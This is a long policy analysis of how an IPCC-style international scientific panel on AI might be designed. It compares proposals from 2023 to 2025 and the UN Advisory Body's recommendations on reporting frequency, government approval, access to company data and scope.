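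| Length of cycle | Numbered generations | Major releases, at the pace of 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years, like the IPCC's | About 4 | About 12 |
| Three years, like IPBES's | 1 or 2 | About 5 |
| One year | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |

The table covers a single company, and someone else might choose different releases as the major ones. Adding other developers would raise every figure.

The IPCC's member governments agreed on the outlines of the main reports for its sixth cycle in 2017, the year before the first GPT model. The cycle's last report came out in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4. An AI panel on that timetable would probably have planned no chapter on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

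To keep up with AI, a panel could report more often than the IPCC does. Velasco and colleagues note that the UN Panel will report every year because AI's capabilities can change fundamentally within months. They also suggest adding short, targeted evaluations to the full reviews, and there are precedents for this. A UN panel on natural resources produces reports on schedules that range from under a year to four years. A group of 15 to 20 marine scientists meets at short notice on new threats such as plastic in the oceans. The IPCC published three special reports on single subjects during its sixth cycle.

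Faster reports get less checking. The IPCC's two rounds of outside review alone normally take almost four months. The UN Panel can issue thematic briefs between its annual reports, but the Council on Foreign Relations points out that these receive less scientific scrutiny. They are best suited to narrow questions on which a few specialists can check the evidence quickly.

Some events will be over before a panel can publish even a brief. In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. No panel could have assessed the evidence in that time, but the IPCC is not expected to respond to individual hurricanes either.

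AI changes too quickly for a panel to follow the IPCC's timetable, but a panel could still work because it mainly has to keep pace with its readers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts AI systems that improve from month to month with major laws that take years to draft, negotiate and implement. A yearly report could therefore reach legislators several times while they were working on one law. Many findings also remain useful after the models studied are out of date. A test score may be obsolete within a year, but evidence on how judges or doctors use a machine's advice could stay useful for much longer.

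### A young and divided science

Pouget and colleagues think AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and they say the areas of scientific agreement are constantly changing. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN Panel, told UN News (2026) that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than scientific understanding. A panel may have little to report beyond scientists' opinions if they do not understand the subject.

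Climate scientists had begun discussing the evidence before governments founded the IPCC in 1988, but they had not settled whether human activity was warming the planet. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 to discuss signs of such warming. The IPCC took until 1995, seven years after its founding, to reach even the cautious conclusion that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate".

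Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, defends the analogy in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). He argues that climate scientists "also vehemently disagreed" and reached a consensus only through sustained effort, so the divisions among AI researchers need not prevent one. Some of those researchers expect AI to replace human labour entirely by 2027, while others regard it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani would give the task of building consensus to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, so he is defending the IPCC's methods more than the idea of a UN body.

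Velasco and colleagues, in their United Nations University brief, draw on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn to explain how scientific consensus forms. Kuhn divided the development of a science into four phases. In "pre-science", researchers have many competing theories and no agreed ground rules. In "normal science", they share a framework and solve puzzles within it. Results that do not fit the framework pile up until they cause a crisis, and a revolution then replaces the framework with a new one. AI sounds most like pre-science, because the field has no consensus on what AI is or what it can do, though the brief does not assign it to a phase.

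The brief also draws on Kuhn for the claim that innovations become established only once scientists agree on what the new science is and how people can use it. AI is a good counterexample, since companies have spread it around the world while researchers still argue about how it works. The brief is more convincing when it argues that consensus requires researchers to repeat each other's results, and different methods and disciplines to reach the same conclusions. It gives the example of genetically modified crops. After decades of studies, toxicologists and epidemiologists concluded that approved crops posed no greater health risk than conventional ones, and the public argument moved to ethics and economics.

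A panel therefore cannot negotiate a consensus if the studies have not been done. It can, however, give researchers common terms, show them which results conflict and tell funders which studies are missing. An early panel could in this way help build the research community it needs. The climate history is consistent with this, though it doesn't prove that the IPCC caused the agreement, since climate research also advanced and the planet kept warming between 1988 and 1995.

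A panel can also report disagreement as a finding. According to Bommasani, IPCC authors try to reach agreement by argument rather than by voting. Where they fail, they express uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, or describe the competing interpretations. Bommasani's example of an open question in AI is whether laws should single out models by the computing power used to train them. President Biden's executive order on AI did this, setting a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others consider them a poor guide to risk, and still others would combine them with other measures. A further complication, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, without training it further. A clear account of this dispute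 could help legislators even while it remains unresolved.

This approach works least well for extreme risks. Bommasani concedes that seeking consensus may have led the IPCC to favour outcomes it could quantify and to play down more extreme possibilities, which are also what AI experts disagree about most. Standard terms for likelihood are little help when nobody has a sound basis for estimating it. In such cases a panel may have to set out the arguments and record who dissents. The interim version of Bengio's report did this on a small scale by publishing an objection from Ireland's adviser that its tone was "excessively negative".

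### Evidence that companies own

Official scientific reports have traditionally relied on peer-reviewed research and data from governments. Pouget and colleagues say an AI panel would need companies to provide safety test results, figures on how widely people use each system, and records of its observed effects. Unlike climate scientists, the panel would depend on the industry it studies for most of its measurements, and competition and legal worries could affect what companies choose to share.

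More academic research would help with only some of this. Bommasani notes that NeurIPS received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet there is very little evidence even on what people use the leading models for. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI attributed the shift of fundamental research into companies partly to the cost of computing power. It hoped that a panel would encourage more work in public institutions, but encouragement will not cover that cost.

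Pouget and colleagues favour trusted intermediaries between companies and scientists, which governments could support with reporting requirements and legal protection for companies that disclose problems honestly. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted institutions to go further and let incident reports and usage data trigger reviews of earlier conclusions. A panel with access to such a system would know which parts of its last report to revisit first. However, there is little evidence that companies would cooperate. Pouget and colleagues cite a single workshop participant, who reported "meaningful interest" from industry.

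Until such a system exists, a panel has to use what developers publish. The UN Panel warned in its preliminary report of July 2026 that companies run many of the safety assessments of their own products (The Next Web, 2026). Tucker and colleagues complain that the same report relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, and did not explain how it had corrected for this. A panel can at least state the source of each figure and give more weight to results that outsiders have reproduced.

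The IPCC's model does not answer this objection, and only companies, or governments with legal powers, can remove the problem. A panel would still be useful. Without one, each ministry would have to read the same company reports on its own, usually with fewer experts. A panel can also tell all of them which important facts nobody outside the companies knows, which might persuade some governments to require disclosure.

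### One panel for many technologies

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of dangers that researchers have described, had grown to 1,600 entries in seven domains by September 2025, according to Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). A group of 40 people could not review them all in a year, and the catalogue doesn't cover AI's benefits.

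The choice of subjects is political because countries want different things from AI. Pouget and colleagues explain that a panel limited to the risks of advanced systems would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the economic benefits, including China, France and many poorer countries. It would also leave out facial recognition and the algorithms that recommend videos and posts, which already affect many people. If the panel covered everything, countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States might object that it was neglecting the risks. AEI also questioned whether the UN wanted the best research on AI or a fairer distribution of its benefits.

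Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that many overlapping bodies will govern AI better than one because of its breadth and speed. They point out that AI has as many uses as electricity but, unlike electricity, has immediate consequences for national security. However, they mainly object to a central regulator modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a scientific panel could easily be part of the network they prefer.

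The climate panel's scope is also broad and contested, ranging from atmospheric physics to economic policy. An AI panel could cover benefits as easily as risks. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a commission to assess AI's dangerous capabilities, its uses in development, and the effects of regulation on innovation.

A panel for AI therefore cannot have a neutral scope, but it can explain how it chose its scope. This explanation matters most to countries without AI researchers of their own. Tech Policy Press warns that the UN Panel's report could become their only frame of reference. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the panel publish how it selects and ranks its topics. Readers could then see whether a subject is missing because the evidence is weak, because no member works on it or because a government objected.

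### What government approval costs and buys

Line-by-line approval is the IPCC feature that critics most want an AI panel to avoid. Tucker and colleagues call it the climate panel's "sharpest independence problem". Pouget and colleagues expect political interests to do the most damage where the science is uncertain, such as when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios. An AI panel would have to assign such likelihoods often. Participants in the *Open Problems* workshop thought government pressure was one reason the IPCC's reports had understated the pace of warming compared with the upper range of model projections.

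There is reason for caution about the common assumption that governments always water down the IPCC's findings. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of the IPCC, describes a preprint by Galiani and colleagues that found the summaries approved by governments more extreme than the chapters behind them. Pielke calls the result preliminary because the data are not yet available.

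The IPCC's process involves delay and bargaining, but it produces findings that negotiators find hard to dismiss. Bommasani notes that once governments have endorsed a summary, they are not supposed to reopen its content in the UN climate talks, which gives it what other researchers have called "perceived binding force". A paper from the German research institute SWP describes the IPCC's social function as creating "a shared basis of reality". Hadrien Pouget argues in *Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* that on global issues scientific independence is often "a recipe for political irrelevance".

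A report can influence the UN's work without intergovernmental approval. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government study of the economics of climate change, did so, as Pouget and his co-authors noted in 2024. Nor does approval guarantee that politicians will accept the findings. American delegates took part in approving the IPCC's earlier summaries, yet President Trump calls climate change a hoax, according to AFP's *To counter climate denial, UN scientists must be 'clear' about human role* (2025). Bremer and Wagner write in *A Model at its Limits* that the IPCC "arguably faces an identity crisis" after almost 35 years, so an AI panel would be copying an institution that is itself under strain.

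Government involvement is worth having, but yearly line-by-line approval is impractical, and small countries would have the most trouble staffing it. In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell identified participation by low- and middle-income countries as one of two main issues for the designers of a new panel on antimicrobial resistance. An AI panel that reports yearly could let governments comment on its drafts but not veto them, or ask them to approve only a longer report every few years. If it does neither, its authority will have to come from the quality of its work, and governments will find it easier to ignore findings they dislike.

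## What other designs did researchers propose?

An AI panel that reports every year cannot follow the IPCC's approval procedure, but it can still involve governments by giving them a slower report of their own or by limiting what they may change in a yearly one. Researchers developed both ideas between 2023 and 2025, and also proposed observatories that would collect data on AI continuously. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, helped write the three most detailed designs, so the points they have in common do not count as three independent judgements.

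### The Commission on Frontier AI

In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* outlined four possible bodies, one of them an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI. Eleven researchers wrote the paper, including Yoshua Bengio, who became chair of the Bletchley report that November, and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The researchers started from the fact that experts disagreed, even on whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. They feared that this disagreement would deepen as AI's effects multiplied and keep governments from acting together. Some dangers might also require action before they appeared, but governments had no widely accepted account of where AI development was heading.

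Besides writing assessments, the commission would try to fill gaps in the research, for example by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. It could also begin with a "conceptual framework", as IPBES did, so that people from different fields would use the same terms. Without shared definitions, two teams could mean different things by a "dangerous capability" and be unable to compare their results.

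Ideally, the main decision-making bodies would represent every region of the world, and the working groups would consist mostly of scientists. The researchers wanted a "clear buffer" between the scientists and policymakers. But they left open how much control governments would have over the text, and suggested that the commission could adopt the IPCC's line-by-line approval if legitimacy mattered most.

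They acknowledged the scientific difficulties. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries, who could draw on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. This scarcity also made political interference more likely. A government can nominate a sympathetic climate scientist, but other scientists in that mature field can recognise claims that do not fit the evidence. Nominees to an AI commission would face less of this scrutiny. They might also find it harder to agree if they represented more countries.

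The researchers concluded that the commission was worth having in most circumstances but might not build a consensus. They thought less formal advisory panels with less political authority might suit the pace of AI better. Three months later, Suleyman and colleagues proposed IPAIS, which was close to that alternative.

The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals, also warns that without decisive evidence, such a body might provoke disputes among AI researchers instead of settling them. It cites the argument that the IPCC could build on almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments. Both points are weaker objections to a commission that only set out to map the disagreement.

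### Observatories and a panel on digital technology

Other researchers thought that governments lacked basic facts more than they lacked a consensus. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, argued that governments could not sensibly regulate what they did not understand, and that developers kept much of the important work secret. Their observatory would have six tasks:

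- keep a standard database of incidents involving AI;
- register the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects;
- collect figures on spending, location and uses;
- run working groups on subjects such as jobs, education and health care;
- offer governments options for regulation, including model laws;
- publish a yearly report, with forecasts for the next two to three years.

Only the working groups and the yearly report resemble a scientific assessment. The database, the register and the figures would need constant updating, more like a statistics office's work. If someone used an AI system to help create a dangerous pathogen, for example, the database entry would describe the system's purpose and how its developer had trained and tested it.

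The developer would hold much of that information. Mulgan and his co-authors wanted the observatory to set rules for access to models, and suggested rewarding whistleblowers, as the US government does. Whistleblowers could reveal what a company would not volunteer, so this idea is stronger than IPAIS's reliance on voluntary sharing. But employees would take a serious risk unless national laws protected them, and an observatory could not pass those laws.

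The observatory's members would include governments, scientific bodies and universities, which would nominate the contributors. Scientists would do most of the work, using information from thousands of other researchers and citizens. Mulgan and colleagues did not specify how the members would vote or who would approve the yearly report. They wanted the observatory to concentrate on facts and let governments decide what should be done, but that is hard to reconcile with drafting model laws.

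They expected legitimacy to be the main difficulty. The observatory would have to convince the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India that it filled a gap, and persuade large companies that they could not control the agenda for long. They noted that the UN had already created many committees on digital technology, generally with little effect.

Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) proposes a five-part system that includes an observatory. The council, an ethics organisation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, developed the framework with the engineering association IEEE. An existing neutral organisation would host the observatory, because a new global body would take too long to create. The observatory would keep four registers, covering harmful incidents, new applications, the history of individual systems, and the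 origins of data, code and models.

The register of systems' histories would be especially useful to poorer countries, where a health ministry with no testers of its own could look up how a diagnostic system had performed elsewhere before buying it. Companies could contribute tools and advice but would have no final say over norms or their enforcement. The council conceded that its outline "begs countless questions", including how to keep the institutions neutral and who would settle political and technical disagreements.

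A third proposal from 2023 was broader. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Bak-Coleman and others wanted an Intergovernmental Panel on Information Technology to study search engines, online banking and social media as well as large language models. Companies build language models into search engines and social media, so a panel on AI alone might study only part of the product. Bak-Coleman's group expected the work to be harder than climate or biodiversity assessment because access to data is restricted, but they hoped the panel would have enough standing to persuade companies to share key data.

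The same review describes an earlier idea from Kemp and others, who supported the Franco-Canadian panel. They suggested a full assessment every three years, with quick reports on special issues in between. This schedule would have matched IPBES's pace and let the panel respond to unexpected developments, but a single body would still have done all the work.

### Two reports instead of one

After a workshop in July 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed that two organisations write two different reports, because they did not think a single report could win broad political support and also be quick and focused.

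The UN would produce the slower one, with scientists and government representatives working together over several years, much as they do in the IPCC. It would cover a wide range of AI's risks and benefits, and separate working groups would make it useful to countries at every level of AI development. The meetings would be valuable in themselves, because many of the officials would meet again in other negotiations. Pouget and his co-authors admitted that this might be too ambitious, since later bodies had not matched the IPCC's influence and intergovernmental institutions were increasingly gridlocked.

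Independent academics would write the other report at least once a year, and it would cover only the risks of advanced AI. They would have editorial control, and governments might only endorse the questions. This would let the academics include forecasts and scenarios, which governments could easily politicise. The report would build on Bengio's but have a permanent home, lasting funding and wider participation.

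Speed was an important reason for the second report. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, which supports the two-track plan, calls time the biggest challenge. By its account, the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report, while some people in the AI industry expected human-level AI within three years.

#### Why not let scientists write the UN report?

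Pouget and his co-authors thought, for two reasons, that a UN report by independent scientists could lose the strengths of both tracks instead of combining them.

A UN body has to serve countries that care more about AI's benefits than about its most extreme dangers, which could limit what it publishes on risk. Even if scientists wrote every word, advanced AI would have to share authors, money and space with many other subjects. The UN secretariat also lacked the technical knowledge of the UK's AI Safety Institute, which had helped greatly with Bengio's report.

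The other reason is legitimacy. On this view, governments accept the IPCC's findings because their own delegates helped settle the text, and the UN's name alone would not have the same effect. A panel that kept governments out of the drafting would lose this advantage while keeping the UN's broad agenda.

The argument about legitimacy is plausible, but the UN's radiation committee is a partial counterexample. Governments provide its data, commission its reports and review drafts, but they do not approve the text, yet General Assembly resolutions still reinforce the committee's standing. Pouget and his co-authors replied that radiation science is relatively stable, that the committee does not address economic benefits or safety standards, and that it has only 31 member countries. Any of these differences could matter, and one example cannot show which. The argument about content is easier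 to answer, because a UN panel could reserve staff and a working group for advanced AI. The paper concedes that if there could be only one process, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

#### Finding a host

The paper rated three organisations that could run the yearly report. "Robustness" here means the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
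|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The safety institutes had technical staff and contacts in industry, but only ten countries, not including China, and the European Union had committed to creating one. The OECD had long experience with yearly expert reports but only 38 members. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations, had wide membership but often depended on project funding. Pouget and colleagues advised keeping the UK-led process going until a replacement was ready.

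They also wanted formal links between the reports. The UN could sign an agreement asking for the yearly report as evidence, and the two organisations could share advisers or staff. The links had to be loose enough that a deadlock at the UN would not delay the yearly report. The UN would also need other sources on advanced AI, or countries with no part in the independent report might reject its conclusions.

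The plan is less detailed about what would happen if the two reports contradicted each other. A government that disliked a warning from the academics could cite a milder sentence in the UN report, which its own delegates had helped write. The two bodies would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

### The Oxford proposal of 2025

By April 2025, UN members had agreed to create a panel and were negotiating its form. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) responded to the zero draft, the first text of those negotiations. They wanted a single body to combine scientific independence with government support every year.

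Their panel would have three layers. At the top, the General Assembly would elect 40 states to an advisory council for three-year terms. Each region would have three or four reserved seats, and an informal norm would ensure that the leading AI countries always had a place. Below the council, a committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report. Four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 experts, would cover capabilities and risks, effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and the UN's development goals.

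#### Limits on industry

The expert committee would exclude anyone whom a company or government currently employed or paid significant sums as a consultant, but former employees could join. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties, for a maximum of 12 across the panel. Companies would have their own advisory council, which would meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on the draft. If its members agreed unanimously, they could add footnotes to the annual report. A civil society council would have the same right.

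These rules would give the panel some of industry's knowledge without letting companies write the main conclusions, but they would also shrink the pool of candidates. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* reports that over 70% of people with AI doctorates were going into industry by 2022, while the share staying in academia had fallen from 42% in 2011 to under 20%. A strict reading of the ban on government employees would also rule out much of the university system in countries where professors are civil servants.

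#### What the council could change

The council could do much more than comment. It would have these powers:

- **The experts.** The UN Secretary-General's digital office would propose the members of the expert committee, and the council would approve them.
- **The wording of the annual report.** The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted for an amendment. A single state could only add a footnote recording its dissent.
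- **The annual report as a whole.** The council would try to approve it by consensus and, failing that, by a two-thirds vote.

It would have no vote on the working groups' six-monthly reports or their special reports on urgent subjects. The groups would publish drafts themselves and finalise them after consulting the expert committee. The council could request a special report, but the chair of the working group would decide whether to write it.

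Under the design by Morse and colleagues, a large majority of members could change the substance of a finding. Suppose the experts write that a certain kind of model makes biological attacks easier, and one powerful country objects. Alone, that country could only add a footnote, as under the Bletchley rules. But if all 40 members voted, 27 of them could rewrite the sentence against the experts' wishes. The IPCC's authors check amendments for scientific accuracy, but Morse and colleagues do not give their experts this role.

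The original sentence would probably remain in a working group's report, where anyone could compare it with the amended version. This would limit the damage, though ministers are more likely to read the annual report. Fourteen states could also deny the annual report the two-thirds vote it needed, and the proposal does not explain what would happen then.

Morse, Trager and Lall based their model partly on two agencies. The International Civil Aviation Organization has a council of 36 states that appoints its main expert body, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a board of 35 that approves safety standards. Both agencies deal with rules, however, which can reasonably be adopted by vote, but a vote is a poor way to settle whether a finding is true. The better defence of the proposal is the practical one that a two-thirds vote prevents one country from blocking a yearly report, and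 the panel would deal with many more politically sensitive subjects than most scientific bodies do.

The paper acknowledges that leaving the leading AI countries off the council would badly damage the panel's credibility, and that an informal norm could not guarantee their election. It also expects the workload to drive some experts away, since the committee would meet monthly and the working groups every two weeks, while most members kept their ordinary jobs. Permanent organisations would therefore serve as vice-chairs to preserve experience. For instance, the UK's AI Safety Institute might support the group on capabilities and risks. The proposal does not identify a source of funding.

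### Designs from the Global South and China

In *Transparency for Trust* (2025), Oliveira, Veiga and colleagues, most of them at the University of São Paulo, proposed a body that would examine governments as well as technology. They objected that a few rich countries and their companies set the terms of AI governance, and that poorer countries often import rules that do not fit their laws or languages. They estimated that less than 10% of AI governance frameworks came from the Global South.

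Researchers proposed a Global Governance Monitoring System, modelled on the IPCC, to assess how well countries and regions govern AI. It would develop common indicators and scorecards, publish a yearly report, and issue alerts on problems such as biased algorithms. The G20, a group of large economies, would convene experts to define its mandate, structure and funding. UN agencies, academic networks and regional coalitions would help decide who could take part. Equal numbers of experts from the Global North and South would design a separate index to rate AI systems for transparency, fairness and cultural responsiveness.

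Oliveira and colleagues admitted that states might resist monitoring, that disputes over indicators could politicise the results, and that the system might take a long time to become credible. These problems are serious because a scorecard embarrasses particular governments, which a review of research usually does not do. Starting in the G20 would also leave most poor countries without a seat of their own while others wrote the mandate.

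Chinese proposals have focused more on where countries should govern AI than on who should write an assessment. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng, Wang and colleagues call for a system centred on the UN. They argue that fragmented governance and export controls leave less room for cooperation. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* describes a separate framework in which 16 organisations address risk management, cooperation and technical standards.

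### One body or several, and where to put governments

The most developed designs answer the basic questions as follows. The two middle columns describe the two reports that Pouget and his co-authors wanted.

| Design choice | Commission on Frontier AI, 2023 | UN report, 2024 | Independent yearly report, 2024 | Oxford proposal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Open | Open; the IPCC is the model | Open | Secretary-General proposes, council of states approves |
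| Who sets the questions | Open | Member governments | Academics; governments may endorse the scope | Four set subjects; experts choose within them |
| Who approves the text | Open; line-by-line approval is an option | Governments, together with scientists | Academics | Council for the annual report; experts for the others |
| Scope | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | AI's risks and benefits | Risks of advanced AI | Capabilities, risks, effects, access and development |
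| Frequency | Open | Every few years | At least yearly | Yearly, with six-monthly group reports |
| Access to company information | Open | Open; trusted intermediaries could help | Trusted intermediaries | Industry council and a few experts with industry ties |
| Money | Open | Open | Long-term commitment; source open | Open |

The case for several bodies is that different tasks need different members. The Carnegie Endowment working paper of March 2024 predicted that overlapping institutions would govern AI, some open to every country and others limited to small groups that could move faster. It suggested dividing the scientific work too, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does among its three assessment panels. It also proposed a service to warn governments of new dangers in real time, as the Financial Stability Board does for the financial system.

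The same Carnegie paper warned that overlapping bodies can duplicate each other's work and leave gaps, and that dissatisfied governments can look for a forum they prefer. Poorer countries may suffer most, since a foreign ministry with two people working on technology can follow one process properly but probably not four. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues that the growing number of high-level AI events has marginalised many developing countries' priorities. It looks to the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, the yearly UN meeting on AI governance, to make the processes more coherent.

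Researchers disagree about how much power governments should have over a panel's text because they disagree about why governments accept scientific findings. Governments should have real power over the text if they accept findings mainly because they took part, but they don't need it if good evidence and independent experts are enough. Morse, Trager and Lall are closer to the first view, and Bommasani, who would have a research conference lead the search for consensus, is closer to the second. Pouget and his co-authors avoided the choice only because they were designing two reports. Anyone designing a single panel has to decide how many governments must agree before a sentence is changed.

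## What did the UN's advisory body recommend?

In September 2024, the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel of 30 to 50 unpaid experts, with no government vote on its findings. Three days later, UN members committed to creating a panel in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. They adopted a few of the recommended features but left most of the rules to later talks. They had been negotiating over a panel since April, before the advisory body had finished its work.

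### From the 2020 Roadmap to 39 experts

UN Secretary-General António Guterres first planned an advisory body on AI in his *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, issued on 11 June 2020, four days before GPAI began work. He counted more than 160 sets of AI principles around the world, with no common platform to connect them. Developing countries were largely absent from the main forums, and he described GPAI as a coalition of mainly like-minded states.

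Under the UN plan, the body would bring together member states, UN agencies, interested companies, universities and civil society groups. It would share best practices and discuss standards. Guterres did not ask it to review research.

The UN Secretary-General appointed the Advisory Body more than three years later, on 26 October 2023, choosing individuals instead of institutions as members. He selected 39 people from 33 countries out of over 2,000 nominations, which came from governments and a public call for candidates, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in a personal capacity for a year. Donors paid for a small secretariat in the office of the UN's technology envoy.

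James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, and Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI, chaired the group. Its members included Mira Murati of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Wendy Hall, and Ian Bremmer, one of the seven people behind IPAIS. Company executives therefore helped design a panel that would study their employers' products, but they were a small minority, and the final report represented a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full.

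Guterres's terms of reference allowed the Advisory Body to go beyond a panel and recommend the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency to govern AI, but none of its seven final recommendations was for an agency.

### A task without an institution

The Advisory Body published its first report, the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, on 21 December 2023, less than two months after its appointment. The report listed seven functions that the international governance of AI should perform, from assessing the technology to enforcing norms. It did not yet propose an institution to carry out any of them.

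The first function was to "assess regularly the future directions and implications of AI". Independent experts would do this "in a manner similar to the IPCC" and report to policymakers "say every six months". A report every six months could serve the same purpose as the IPCC's reports, but it would leave too little time for the IPCC's rounds of review.

A table in the interim report adds to the confusion. Under "scientific assessment", it describes a public review of AI policies at least every six months, which would cover laws and strategies rather than research. Another task was to grade existing and upcoming AI models on a scale from "untenable" risk to low or none. That is closer to a regulator's job, because a model that a UN body graded "untenable" would be hard to sell. The Advisory Body thought institutions could take on both tasks within 6 to 12 months, which was very optimistic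 for the grading.

The Advisory Body was itself the first to weaken the UN proposal, since its final report asked for less on company information than its interim report had. In the interim report, it wanted the assessments to include "arrangements with companies on access to information", although it did not specify whether companies would have to agree to them. In its September recommendation, it mentioned only a need for companies to share information with the wider AI community.

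### Objections to the interim report

David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, welcomed the Advisory Body's concern about the concentration of power over AI but found its principles too abstract to govern anything. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, Kaye (2024) pointed out that the interim report never mentioned the UN's human rights office and did not consider competition law as a remedy for concentrated power. He also thought it unclear what "multistakeholder" governance would mean in practice. He wanted civil society groups, technical experts and universities to have seats in the new bodies and even chair some of them.

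The final report covers some of these gaps. The Advisory Body named the human rights office as a source of expertise, suggested workshops on competition law, and proposed that human rights law guide the panel's choice of relevant risks. It did not give seats on the panel to civil society, because members would represent only themselves.

The US government objected to the panel itself. In comments written after 21 March 2024 on the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, it called proposals for new panels and other mechanisms "premature". It argued that the IPCC had succeeded because some evidence and consensus on climate change already existed. AI researchers, it said, could not agree on what kind of evidence would support a claim about where AI was heading, so a panel's report would "reflect the particular intuitions of the selected experts".

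This is a good argument against a panel that promises a single authoritative view, but a much weaker one against a panel that describes where scientists disagree. Climate scientists had not reached a consensus either when the IPCC began. The Advisory Body's final design was closer to the second kind, since the panel would identify both areas of consensus and areas that needed more research.

The United States preferred to strengthen existing UN agencies. The Food and Agriculture Organization could study AI's uses in food security, for example, and the World Meteorological Organization its uses in forecasting. The Advisory Body replied in general terms that no agency's mandate covered AI as a whole. It cited a survey of 57 UN bodies, 44 of which responded, that found 50 documents on AI governance scattered among them. The American approach would work for a crop-forecasting system, but no single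 agency's mandate covers a chatbot that gives medical advice, writes software and helps fraudsters.

### Recommendation 1

The Advisory Body released its final report on 19 September 2024. It had consulted more than 2,000 people and reviewed over 250 written submissions, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Its first recommendation was an independent international scientific panel, which would publish:

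- a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties;
- a digest every three months on areas where AI could help achieve the UN's development goals, especially neglected ones;
- ad hoc reports on emerging issues, in particular new risks or serious gaps in governance.

The yearly report is a conventional scientific assessment. The digests would have been more one-sided, because they would have covered where AI could help and not whether it did. They would have given the panel something to offer countries that worried more about missing AI's benefits than about its dangers. The ad hoc reports might have drawn the panel towards policy advice, since an expert who identifies a gap in governance is usually suggesting that someone fill it.

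#### Members and meetings

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended that the panel start with 30 to 50 members from a range of disciplines, balanced by region and gender. Governments could nominate candidates and individuals could nominate themselves, as they had for the Advisory Body. The Secretary-General chose the Advisory Body's members and would presumably have chosen the panel's too, although the recommendation did not specify this. Self-nomination would have protected the panel somewhat from political selection, because scientists could apply even if their governments disliked their work. The recommendation included no rule on conflicts of interest.

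The panel's members would serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. They would meet online and perhaps twice a year in person, sometimes in cities in the Global South. The panel's first term would last three to five years, and members might rotate during that time. The Secretary-General would review whether to extend the term.

Producing a yearly report and four digests a year, plus any ad hoc reports, was a lot to ask of volunteers. IPCC authors are also volunteers, but hundreds of them share the work over several years. The Advisory Body expected the panel to form working groups, recruit extra people for them and draw on networks of universities. It also expected the panel to build on work by the OECD, GPAI and Bengio's team, and not necessarily to do its own research. With that help, the 30 to 50 members might have managed the workload, but they would have been more like editors than authors.

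#### Control of the work

A steering committee would set the research agenda, oversee resources, and review the panel's activities and "deliverables". The Advisory Body did not specify who would sit on the committee or what its review would involve. If the committee could ask for changes to a draft, its membership would matter as much as the panel's. Governments had seats on GPAI's steering committee.

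The panel would be independent, "particularly in relation to its findings and conclusions", and governments would have no role in approving its text. Pouget and his co-authors had warned against this kind of design a month earlier. The Advisory Body relied on the UN's reputation and its own method of choosing experts to make governments take the findings seriously.

As an early test of the panel's usefulness, the Advisory Body recommended that the panel coordinate work on defining degrees of openness in AI. Companies use the term "open-source AI" for products that range from fully public models to ones that disclose very little, and the Advisory Body thought corporate interests often influenced the definition. Defining degrees of openness would have helped officials decide what a law on "open" models covers, but it would also have drawn the panel into a commercial dispute.

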